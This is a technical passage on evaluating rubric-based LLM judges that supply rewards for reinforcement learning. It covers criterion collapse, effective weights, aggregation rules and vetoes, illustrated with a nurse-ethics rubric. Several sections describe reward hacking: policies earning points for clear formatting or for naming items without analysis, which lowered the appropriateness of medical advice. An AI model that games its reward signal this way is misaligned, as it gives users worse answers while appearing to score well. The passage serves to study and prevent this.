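The slope of the logistic function is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope with respect to Δ is therefore β*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) for the C3 judge and αβ*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) for the overall judge. Putting these into the formula and dividing gives:

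$$\frac{I_2}{I_1}=\alpha^2\,\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}$$

When both judgments are nearly even, the fraction on the right is about 1, so the ratio is about α². If C3 has a share of 0.2, an overall comparison gives about 4% as much information about C3 as a comparison on C3 alone. Information from independent comparisons adds up, so a developer would need about 25 overall comparisons to match one on C3. C5, which has 1 of the 14 points in the nurse rubric, would need about 196. In a rubric with 23 equal criteria, each would need about 529.

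These multiples change when the judgments are lopsided. If both probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9, the multiple of 25 could range from 9 to 69. The calculation also favors the overall judge by treating *Z* as known, although a preference label doesn't show how much of the difference came from the other criteria. But it also assumes that the judge distinguishes responses equally well in both tasks. If judging C3 alone is harder and β is half as large, the 25 drops to about 6.

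Motwani and colleagues built a training method that adds criteria to the reward gradually and has the judge compare answers on one criterion at a time. On HealthBench, it raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary reward based on the whole rubric. But adding the criteria gradually accounts for much of this gain, since a version that did so with absolute scores instead of comparisons gained 13.4%. None of their comparisons isolates the benefit of judging criteria separately.

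### Comparing correlations with the teacher and with people

To look for collapse, a developer can have the small judge, its teacher and several people judge the same answers, and calculate how strongly the verdicts on each pair of criteria correlate. In the nurse example, this works for C1 to C5 but not for the criterion about advising deception, because nearly every answer meets it and verdicts that hardly vary can't correlate meaningfully with anything.

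Some correlation between the criteria is real, because an answer can't explain how two interests bear on each other without naming both. Any answer that meets C3 should therefore also meet C1 and C2. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey of rubrics that a plain weighted sum ignores such prerequisites. If a small judge's scores correlate much more strongly across criteria than people's scores on the same answers, the judge may not be judging the criteria separately.

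The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix summarize the pattern. They measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction, and with five criteria they always add up to 5. If every pair has the same correlation *r*, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 4*r* and the other four are 1 − *r*. The effective number of dimensions is:

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

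For a correlation of 0.3, this is 25/(2.2² + 4 × 0.7²), or about 3.7. For 0.8, it is 25/(4.2² + 4 × 0.2²), or about 1.4.

| Correlation between criteria | Eigenvalues | Effective dimensions | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.2, then 0.7 four times | 3.7 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 4.2, then 0.2 four times | 1.4 | 0.95 |

A high value in the last column doesn't show that a judge scores the criteria separately. The column gives Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently scores on the items of a test rise and fall together. Test designers usually want it to be high, but here a judge that has merged five criteria into little more than one gets 0.95. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) adds that alpha depends partly on the answers in the sample, so it isn't a property of the judge alone. The same is true of the effective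 number of dimensions.

Without human scores for comparison, all the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* would seem to have badly blurred the five essay competencies together. People's scores on those competencies had an average correlation of 0.64, which corresponds to about 1.9 dimensions. The judges' average correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, or about 2.6 to 1.4 dimensions.

If the correlations differ between pairs, the developer should use the actual eigenvalues, because an average of 0.3 made up of zeros and 0.6s gives about 3 dimensions rather than 3.7. The measure is also useful only alongside accuracy on each criterion, because a judge that gave random verdicts would score a perfect 5.0, since its verdicts would be uncorrelated.

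The small judge needs to be compared with people as well as with its teacher, because the teacher may also fail to judge the criteria separately, and judges tend to resemble each other. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of answers with graded scales. On essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people.

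Earlier studies found signs of collapse in large models. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 score summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Most correlations between its scores for different qualities were much higher than those between experts' scores, and its scores for one quality sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different quality better than their scores for the same one. Its written explanations also discussed qualities other than the one it was supposed to assess, which may explain these results.

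*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same "quality" factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, so it hadn't merged entirely with style. The analysis included no human scores, so some of the overlap may come from answers that really were good in all three ways.

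In *JUDGE ANYTHING* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), five multimodal models and ten expert annotators chose between pairs of answers, both overall and on six dimensions such as relevance, clarity and completeness. When the answers were text about an image, video or recording, people's choices on the dimensions were fairly independent of their overall choice, while the models' choices tended to follow their overall impression.

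The pattern reversed when the task was to produce images, video or audio. Correlations rose by about 0.2 for people and fell for the models. Pu and colleagues attribute this to dimensions that made little sense for the task, such as the "coherence" of a soundtrack, where the models often declared a tie. A low correlation can therefore come from criteria that don't apply, and a developer should check for that before treating it as a sign of careful judging.

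Each dilemma in *MoReBench* has its own criteria, so the developer needs many answers to the same dilemma. If a dilemma has 23 criteria, two hundred answers would require 4,600 verdicts. GPT-5 would cost around $100, at about two cents per verdict, but few developers could pay experts to judge that many answers for more than a handful of dilemmas.

### Changing one criterion at a time

Editing answers can show whether clarity caused the judge to credit C3 or whether the clear answers simply had better explanations, which correlations can't show. The developer edits an answer so that only one criterion's verdict should change, then records which verdicts do.

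Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality of a text. To damage fluency, for instance, one edit turned "call" into "call and ring up", and to create a contradiction, another reversed whether a person would phone a friend. GPT-4 made the edits to 1,000 texts from worked examples, and people checked samples. For criterion *i* and edit *j*, the measure is the average fall in the judge's score *M* over *N* texts:

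$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[M_i(x_k)-M_i(p_j(x_k))\big]$$

Here *x* is the original text and *p*(*x*) is the edited one. The fall in score should be clear for the target criterion and for any broader criterion that includes it, and zero for the rest. GPT-4 still confused the criteria in these tests, even though the researchers had defined each criterion carefully to rule out vague wording as the cause.

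For the nurse rubric, a developer could start with 100 answers that meet C3, C4 and C5 according to people, and make three edited versions of each. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | C3 verdict changes | C4 verdict changes | C5 verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the explanation of how the interests bear on each other | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Delete all options but one | 12 | 88 | 5 |
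| Put the steps in a confusing order | 45 | 10 | 92 |

Averaged over the three criteria, this judge catches 70% of the relevant changes and leaves 86% of the other verdicts unchanged. These averages obscure a problem with C3, whose verdict changes more often when the steps are out of order than when the explanation is missing. A policy could therefore earn C3's 3 points more reliably by putting its steps in order than by connecting the two interests. Damage to clarity similarly affected Multi-Head ProbeRM's accuracy score.

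A judge can also fail by keeping its verdict when an edit should change it, and counting only unwanted changes would miss this. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which small edits should change the verdict. With cut-offs that kept at least 90% of verdicts stable under irrelevant edits, the judges on average kept 94.5% stable but reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The two figures need to be read together, because a judge that gave every claim the same verdict would score 100% on stability and zero on sensitivity.

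The judges were better at noticing when a claim covered more cases ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than when it was stated more strongly ("substantially and consistently improves" instead of "may improve"). The difference was 12 percentage points, and all seven judges showed it. Ethics judges might have a similar weakness, though nobody appears to have tested this. For example, they might notice when an answer leaves out an affected person but not when it turns a tentative argument into a confident one.

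When criteria depend on each other, it is hard to make an edit that affects only one. Removing every mention of the colleague's stake makes the response fail both C2 and C3, so the judge should change both verdicts. Shuffling the steps might also break the explanation, and then a changed verdict on C3 would be correct. People therefore have to check every criterion after every edit, including those whose verdicts should stay the same.

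A deleted passage can also leave an awkward gap, and the judge may react to the gap rather than to the missing content. Testing additions as well as deletions helps to separate these effects. For example, Answer B should earn C3 once it includes a sentence explaining how the colleague's fear of punishment bears on the patient's claim. The developer should also have the judge assess some unedited answers twice, to see how many verdicts change by chance.

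### Looking for the criteria inside the judge

If the judge fails these tests, it may have lost the distinction between the criteria, or it may still represent the distinction but not use it. A developer can investigate which by training a linear probe for each criterion on the judge's activations.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on their benchmark, MRMBench, which has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze each reward model and trained a classifier on the activations from which the model calculates its score. No model ranked high on every task. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average on the easy version of the benchmark, 79.6%, but it scored 90.9% on harmlessness and only 69.9% on coherence.

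Some of the high scores may only reflect unbalanced labels. Five models of different sizes and families all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would make sense if their probes gave nearly every answer the more common label. A developer testing an ethics judge should compare each probe's score with the score from always choosing the more common label, or use a balanced test set.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each one to train a policy. For every dimension, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained policy beat its starting point. This suggests that probes could help predict how well a policy will do before it is trained. However, more preference data could have improved probe accuracy and the policies for separate reasons, so the correlation doesn't establish that the policies benefited from the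 information the probes found.

As a simplified example of how a reward can ignore such information, suppose the judge's activations for an answer contain just two numbers, one for clarity and one for how well the answer connects the interests.

| | Clarity | Connection | Judge's score for C3 (clarity + 0.1 × connection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

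A probe that reads the second number finds, correctly, that A meets C3 and B doesn't. But the judge's own readout depends almost entirely on the first number, and it credits B. Raising the connection from 0.1 to 0.9 would add only 0.08 to an answer's score.

The developer could use the probe itself as the readout, as Xie and colleagues did, so that what the probe detects affects the reward. But if clarity and connection went together in the training answers, the C3 probe may have learned to detect clarity instead. The developer would need to test it on answers like A and B, where the two don't go together.

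In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined the internals of two reward models with 8 billion parameters. Skywork produces a single score, while ArmoRM combines 19 separate objectives. Each model's final score is a weighted sum of its activations, so Nadaf could calculate how much each of 64 internal components appeared to contribute. He then replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a worse answer and measured how much the reward changed.

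The layers' apparent contributions didn't predict the effects of replacing their activations. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On a helpfulness example, Skywork's last layers appeared to contribute most, but replacing activations in its first layers had the largest effects. Later layers can often compensate for each other, but they can't recover what an early layer loses. Nadaf used only one pair of answers per quality for this test, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

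Nadaf also used the library to measure whether the models rely on the same components for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap between the top ten components for each quality averaged 0.88 in Skywork and 0.50 to 0.58 in ArmoRM. We would expect this if a single-score model like Skywork merges qualities that a model with several objectives, like ArmoRM, keeps apart. The evidence is weak, though, because Nadaf picked the top components by their apparent contributions, which he found in his own test to be a poor guide to which components matter. Overlap also doesn't necessarily mean the qualities are merged, since one component can carry distinct information about several of them.

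A more direct test for C3 would be to run the judge on Answer A with and without its connecting passage, swap activations between the two runs, and check whether the C3 verdict changes with them. Testing all 64 components took Nadaf about 30 minutes per pair on one high-end graphics processor. That is practical for diagnosing a few dozen cases, but too slow for routine checks during training.

### Separate calls and separate heads

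Giving the judge one criterion per call removes the influence of the other criteria in the prompt. This reduced halo in the essay audit and raised accuracy in Pan and colleagues' tests, but a training step with a typical *MoReBench* rubric would take about 47,000 calls. Rao and Callison-Burch report that cost rises far less than the number of calls. A developer running a small judge locally can save even more by processing the question and answer once and reusing the result for every criterion.

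Scoring each criterion in a separate call can't stop the judge from forming an overall impression each time it reads the answer. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the judges shared many errors whether they saw one criterion or the whole rubric. If a small judge has learned to treat clear answers as meeting C3, it will credit Answer B even when C3 is the only criterion in the prompt.

Comparing answers in pairs on each criterion, as Motwani and colleagues do, takes more compute. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so 23 criteria would need 644 comparisons per question, compared with 184 yes-or-no verdicts.

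An option that uses less compute is to train the judge to give the same verdicts in one call as in separate calls. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the judge writes an analysis of every criterion, and a slowly updated copy of the same model processes each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training then moves the judge's word probabilities toward the copy's. For Qwen3-8B, the share of one-call verdicts that matched the separate-call verdicts rose from 81.9% to 87.4% on HealthBench and from 77.4% to 91.4% on research questions. Qwen3-32B didn't improve on HealthBench. The method needs no human labels, but it can't correct verdicts the model gets wrong when judging a criterion alone.

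Separate heads, which are small classifiers that share one model, add almost no computation because the model processes the answer once and each head then classifies it on its own criterion. This suits a fixed list of criteria, but a new dilemma with 23 new criteria would need 23 new heads and labelled answers to train them. Separate heads can also learn to use the same feature. If C3 and C5 nearly always have the same label in the training data, both heads can rely on clarity and still fit the labels.

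Fixing that last problem requires different training answers. A developer can include pairs like A and B and reuse some of the single-criterion edits as training examples, holding out the rest for testing. The teacher has to label them only once. The verdicts on C3 and C5 would then differ often enough that a judge relying on clarity would make visible mistakes.

The developer could then use separate calls only for the criteria that still fail the edit test. If these were the logical-process criteria, which make up about a quarter of *MoReBench*, a 23-criterion rubric would need roughly six separate calls and one joint call for the rest. A training step would take about 14,000 calls instead of 47,000.

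## Testing whether the criteria still count as the rubric says

A small judge can consider each criterion separately and get every verdict right, but still give the criteria the wrong influence on the reward. This can happen when the reward uses the judge's probabilities, because the judge may be more confident about some criteria than others. Meeting a criterion can then raise the reward by an amount, called its effective weight, that differs from the weight written in the rubric.

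### How a judge with perfect verdicts can favor one answer

Suppose the judge in the nurse example gives C3 a probability of 0.6 when an answer explains how the two interests bear on each other and 0.4 when it doesn't. Concrete options (C4) and clear steps (C5) are easier to spot, so the judge gives each of them 0.9 when present and 0.1 when absent. With a cutoff of 0.5, every verdict is correct, and the judge would score perfectly on any measure of agreement. Each criterion's effective weight is its written weight multiplied by the rise in probability when an answer meets it.

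| Criterion | Written weight | Probability if unmet | Probability if met | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3: connects the interests | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C4: compares options | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| C5: sets out clear steps | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

C3 is worth three times as much as C5 in the rubric but less than C5 in the reward. The rubric scores Answers A and B equally, but in the reward A gains 0.6 points on B through C3 and loses 2.4 through C4 and C5. B therefore finishes 1.8 points ahead, or 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale.

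If the judge also gives a probability of 0.9 to each criterion that both answers satisfy, A gets 9.3 points and B gets 11.1. The other two answers in the group still get 7 and 3 points, so B's advantage rises from +0.90 to +1.16 and A's falls to +0.56.

Turning the probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts would restore the tie between A and B, but it would not help a judge that makes more mistakes on C3 than on C4, because those mistakes shrink C3's effective weight in the same way.

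### Estimating effective weights

In the most direct method, people mark a set of answers against the rubric. The developer then takes the judge's average C3 score on answers that meet C3, subtracts its average on answers that don't, and multiplies the difference by 3 to get C3's effective weight. Small samples give rough estimates. With 50 answers of each kind, the effective weight of 1.5 points in the first section's example would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 2.

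This calculation misses any spillover onto other criteria. Editing answers captures it, because the developer can see how the whole reward changes. In the invented edit test from the previous section, if every changed verdict reduced the answer's credit, deleting the passage that connects the interests lowered the reward by an average of 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.06 = 1.04 points. Putting the steps in a confusing order lowered it by an average of 3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.92 = 2.47 points, more than twice as much.

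Some judges give only one overall score, so there are no criterion scores to compare. Researchers who study human judgment handle such cases with a method called policy capturing, where "policy" means a person's way of deciding and not a model in training. They regress the overall judgments on the features of each case:

$$S_i=b_0+\sum_k b_k Y_{ik}+e_i$$

*S* is the judge's overall score for answer *i*, *Y* is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if not, and *e* is the part of the score that the criteria don't explain. The coefficient *b* is the criterion's estimated effective weight. If people supply the values of *Y*, *b* measures how much an answer's score rises when it actually meets the criterion. If the values are the judge's own verdicts, *b* measures only how the judge combines those verdicts and doesn't show whether they are correct.

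Correlated criteria make the estimates unstable. The regression can tell C3 and C5 apart only through answers that meet one and not the other. Suppose half of all answers meet each criterion and the correlation between them is 0.9. In a sample of 100 answers, only about five will meet just one of the two. For two criteria with correlation *r*, the standard error of each weight grows by this factor:

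$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

When the correlation between the C3 and C5 scores is 0.9, the standard error of each weight is multiplied by 2.3. If the judge's overall scores typically differ from the regression's predictions by 2 points, the standard error rises from 0.40 to 0.92. An effective weight of 1.5 could then be estimated anywhere from about −0.3 to 3.3. The sum of the two weights stays fairly precise, with a standard error of 0.41, so the developer might learn that C3 and C5 are together worth 3 points but not how those points are split between them.

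Adding more answers of the same kind helps slowly. A better approach is to write answers in which the criteria vary as independently as the rubric allows. An answer can't meet C3 without meeting C1 and C2, so only 20 of the 32 pass/fail patterns for C1 to C5 can occur. A developer could write several answers for each of the 20.

*JudgeProfile* applied the regression at a much larger scale. Across 50,013 pairs of answers, it predicted 21 judges' choices from their verdicts on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. For each judge, the weights estimated from separate halves of the data agreed closely, with reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.609. Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change which criteria count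 most, even when both recognize the same qualities in an answer.

### Reward gain imbalance

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues gave a general account of the problem in the nurse example. They define a criterion's "reward gain" as the judge's average score on answers that meet the criterion minus its average score on answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its written weight multiplied by this gain. They measured gains on Xie and colleagues' general questions, which have six criteria and four answers each. With Mistral-7B as the judge and probabilities as scores, the average gain was 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so some criteria had almost their full weight and others had very little.

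The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores until every criterion has a gain of 1. Fan and colleagues tested this, using the correct labels to calculate the gains, and also tested their own remedy, which clips extreme scores. The table shows how often the reward ranked all the answers to a question in order of how many criteria they met.

| Judge and questions | Raw scores | Equalized gains | Clipped scores |
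|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Xie and colleagues' questions | 75.3% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub questions | 14.9% | 12.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Xie and colleagues' questions | 84.9% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub questions | 37.0% | 22.0% | 42.1% |

Equalizing the gains made the ranking worse every time, because it also magnifies noise. To give C3 a gain of 1, the developer must divide its scores by 0.2. If the judge's probability for C3 varies by 0.1 between answers for reasons unrelated to C3, that variation becomes 0.5, or 1.5 points of reward. The same variation on C5 becomes 0.125 points. The experiment may exaggerate the damage, though, since it calculated each gain from the four or six answers to one question, and a gain calculated from so few can be tiny by chance. A correction based on hundreds of answers might do better.

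Fan and colleagues also split the reward difference between two answers into three parts. One part reflects how many more criteria the better answer meets, another comes from unequal gains, and the rest is noise. In a weighted version of this split, the whole 1.8-point gap between A and B comes from unequal gains. Unequal gains can also help, when the better answer meets the criteria that the judge scores most decisively. Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favored the better answer, and 86.4% when they favored the worse one.

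For each question, the clipping method sorts the judge's scores for all answers and criteria, divides them into a low and a high cluster, and uses their medians as a floor and a ceiling. This prevents one extreme score from outweighing several moderate ones. The improvements in ranking were mostly small, and in one of the four settings clipping beat the best alternative by a single question.

The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, using three random starts per method. Its score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, rose from 43.3 to an average of 52.2 with clipping, 48.5 with probabilities and 45.8 with raw scores. They didn't train a policy with yes-or-no verdicts, which would have been a useful comparison.

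Clipping can limit a criterion that counts too much, but it can't strengthen one that counts too little. If A and B are the only answers in the group, the floor and ceiling equal the scores for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, so clipping changes nothing and B still wins. Raising C3's written weight from 3 to 12 would restore its share relative to C4 and C5, but it would also quadruple the noise from C3. A judge that recognizes C3 more reliably would be better.

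### Adding verdicts or asking for one score

In explicit aggregation, code multiplies each criterion's verdict by its weight and adds up the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The explicit version weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid at 0.9. In the implicit version, the judge saw these labels as words and rated each answer from 1 to 10.

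Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed sums "can be brittle", though they are easier to interpret. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained policies, so the evaluation may have favored policies that had learned to do well under its overall scoring.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) still uses this approach, combining overall ratings from two judges and giving more influence to the one whose rating is more certain. If the judges prioritize the criteria differently, the combined rating favors the more certain judge's priorities, whether or not they match the rubric.

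An implicit reward doesn't force the judge to apply the written weights. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. The judge may have ignored the labels, or it may have used them without affecting what the policy learned. *JudgeProfile* gives some reason to suspect that labels have limited control over how a judge weights the criteria. Giving Qwen3.5-4B a rubric made its choices more accurate but moved its estimated weights further from the target.

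The best-known evidence that judges have hidden priorities is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, *Style Outweighs Substance* had four judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, compare answers overall and on five criteria, without telling them how to weigh the criteria. The correlations below are averages over the four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
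| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures aren't effective weights, because the criteria were correlated with one another and most of the models had nearly the same safety score, which limits how strongly safety could correlate with anything. An editing experiment gives better evidence. Changing one important fact in every answer reduced a model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone reduced it by 96%. Although the sarcastic edit changed every sentence and the factual edit only one claim, a penalty seven times as large is still hard to defend.

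### When the rubric leaves a conflict open

When two answers each win on a different criterion, a rubric without weights doesn't determine which is better. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge picks a winner anyway without stating the trade-off behind the choice. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, released in November 2026, measures how often this happens.

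To rule out misreading, they gave six open-weight judges the exact results of each comparison on five criteria. The answers came from simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. The judges had to pick a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on at least one criterion, the judges had to declare the case undetermined. The instructions prohibited inferring weights or counting which answer won on more criteria.

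With reasoning switched off, all six judges correctly handled every case that had no conflict. In the 1,345 conflicts, the share in which a judge picked a winner ranged from 9% to 81%. Among the three judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters, OLMo-Hybrid-7B picked a winner in 18% of conflicts, Qwen3-8B in 26% and GLM-4-9B in 81%.

Many of these choices depended on the order of the answers. In 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B chose the answer in the same position before and after the researchers swapped the answers. The six judges made a total of 577 choices that stayed with the same answer after the swap, all for the answer that won on more criteria. A judge that counted criteria this way would prefer B to A in the nurse example, since B wins on C4 and C5 and A wins only on C3.

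Reasoning nearly eliminated the violations. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't determine a trade-off that nobody has specified. In a separate test, GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves, with no instructions about conflicts. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgments on conflicting cases, and gave no premise for the choice in 119 of those. When given the explicit rule, it never picked a winner in these cases.

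In a moral dilemma, people often disagree about which duty should come first. Two answers might meet all of the nurse's criteria, and so get equal scores under the rubric, even though one puts the patient's claim to the truth first and the other puts fairness to the colleague first. A judge giving an overall score might consistently rate one slightly higher, and because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, even a slight preference can strongly push the policy toward that answer. The policy would then learn a ranking of duties that no expert chose. TradeoffBench shows that some small judges settle conflicts even when instructed not to, but it can't show how often this happens in ethics or which duties judges would favor.

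Pan and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which an answer wins only if it scores higher under every set of weights that the rubric's authors would accept. The difference between the scores of A and B is the weight of C3 minus the weights of C4 and C5. If the expert would accept any weight within one point of the written ones, this difference ranges from 2 − 3 − 2 = −3 to 4 − 1 − 0 = +3. Neither answer scores higher under all of these weights, so they should get the same reward.

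### Whose priorities do learned weights encode?

A developer can learn the criteria's weights instead of setting them equal or writing them by hand. Yang, Pan and colleagues (October 2026) argue for this in *Not All Criteria Matter* with an example about the capital of France. Under equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscored a correct answer without them. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem by rewarding the same merit several times, as in the climbing rubric from MoReBench.

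In their method, a language model compares the criteria two at a time and decides which matters more for the question. It sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two decisions agree. The method records each of these preferences as a fixed ratio α and calculates the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model repeats them.

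When GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, the weighted scores identified the preferred answer more often than equally weighted scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Policies trained with these weights also did better on most general tests. But Yang and colleagues removed any weights that came with the rubrics, so their results don't show whether GPT-4.1's priorities are better than an expert's.

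The choice of α can decide close cases. Suppose GPT-4.1 ranks C3 above C4 and C4 above C5, as the expert did. If we consider only these three criteria, an α of 2 gives them 49%, 31% and 20% of the weight, and B narrowly beats A. An α of 3 gives them 58%, 28% and 14%, and A wins clearly. Yang and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark and report that average accuracy is stable at 2 and above. But the average could stay stable even if many verdicts between answers like A and B reversed, and the expert's ranking of the criteria doesn't establish which α is right.

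Preference benchmarks also differ in which answers they favor. *JudgeProfile* found that longer answers tended to win in the Nectar dataset and lose in PPE Best-of-K, so whether learned weights reward or penalize length would depend on the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that specialized fields may need comparisons from experts. In ethics, the MoReBench experts have already weighted their criteria from −3 to +3, and replacing those weights with a language model's would discard some of the expert judgment the rubric was meant to supply.

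Learned weights are easier to defend when their purpose is to make the reward match the expert's ranking. Xie and colleagues' questions give hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1, and Fan and colleagues used these official weights to define the correct order of the answers. Even so, using the official weights in the reward produced slightly fewer correct orderings than equal weights in four of ten tests. Weights from a tiny network trained on the judge's scores did better than equal weights in nine of the ten. The network could compensate for the judge's uneven gains, which the official weights do not correct for.

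This may not take many labels. *JudgeProfile* kept the judges' verdicts on attributes fixed and learned new weights from 256 overall preferences per dataset. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised agreement with the reference labels from 66.7% to 70.8%, while fine-tuning the model on the same labels gave 66.4%. With the full training data, fine-tuning did better than reweighting for three of the four judges tested. The full method takes 174 calls per pair because it judges 87 attributes in both orders, but an expert rubric has far fewer criteria and would need fewer calls.

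The developer still has to decide which experts' preferences to learn. Pan and colleagues examined this with MultiPref, a dataset in which several people rated the same answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They picked a winner only when one answer was at least as good on all three criteria. The winner differed from a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when they used that rater's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other raters. These were ordinary preference ratings, not ethical analyses, but the result suggests that a panel's average can be a poor substitute for any one member's judgment.

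### Should points elsewhere offset a grave wrong?

Even a judge that applied the expert's weights perfectly would let an answer's other merits make up for terrible advice. For example, the answer that meets C1 to C5 but recommends lying to the patient would still tie with A and B. Even moral theories that allow good consequences to justify a lie don't support this trade-off, because clear steps and a list of options are merits of the answer, not benefits to the patient.

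*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how this kind of compensation affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with an ordinary weighted sum, then used a language model to score it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find.

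| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Changing the weights didn't help, but changing how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the loss. No version came close to the untrained policy's appropriateness. Edits made before training had already revealed the problem. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The one-score version did as well as any, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' results, but it leaves the developer with no record of how the judge weighed the criteria.

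With grouping, an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. A veto sets the whole reward to zero if the answer violates a particular criterion. The table shows both applied to the nurse rubric, with C1, C2 and C3 as one group worth 8 points.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Meets C1 to C5 but advises deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 11 | 11 | 11 |
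| C1 to C3 must hold together | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Veto on C6 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Both | 11 | 6 | 0 |

Grouping finally puts A ahead of B, because an answer no longer earns credit for naming the two interests unless it also connects them. Grouping does not affect the deceptive answer, whose violation lies outside the group. Only the veto removes that answer's reward.

Researchers have tried several versions of the veto. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer breaks any of a set of rules against reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, is milder and penalizes only the dimension in which the violation occurs.

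These rules increase the effect of judging errors. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that A advises deception, perhaps because A discusses lying to reject it. Under the weighted sum, A drops from 11 points to 8, and its advantage in the group of four falls from +0.90 to +0.26. Under the veto, A drops to zero and its advantage becomes −1.27, so training pushes the policy away from a good answer. With grouping, if the judge misses C3 in an answer that meets C1 to C3, the answer loses 8 points instead of 3.

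Vetoes can also reduce general quality. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three policies on general and science questions. With a veto, the policies' average scores were 3 to 5 points lower than with the best weighted sum. Rewards based on the lowest criterion score did about as badly. The benchmarks didn't count serious errors separately, so the policies with lower averages could still have made fewer of them.

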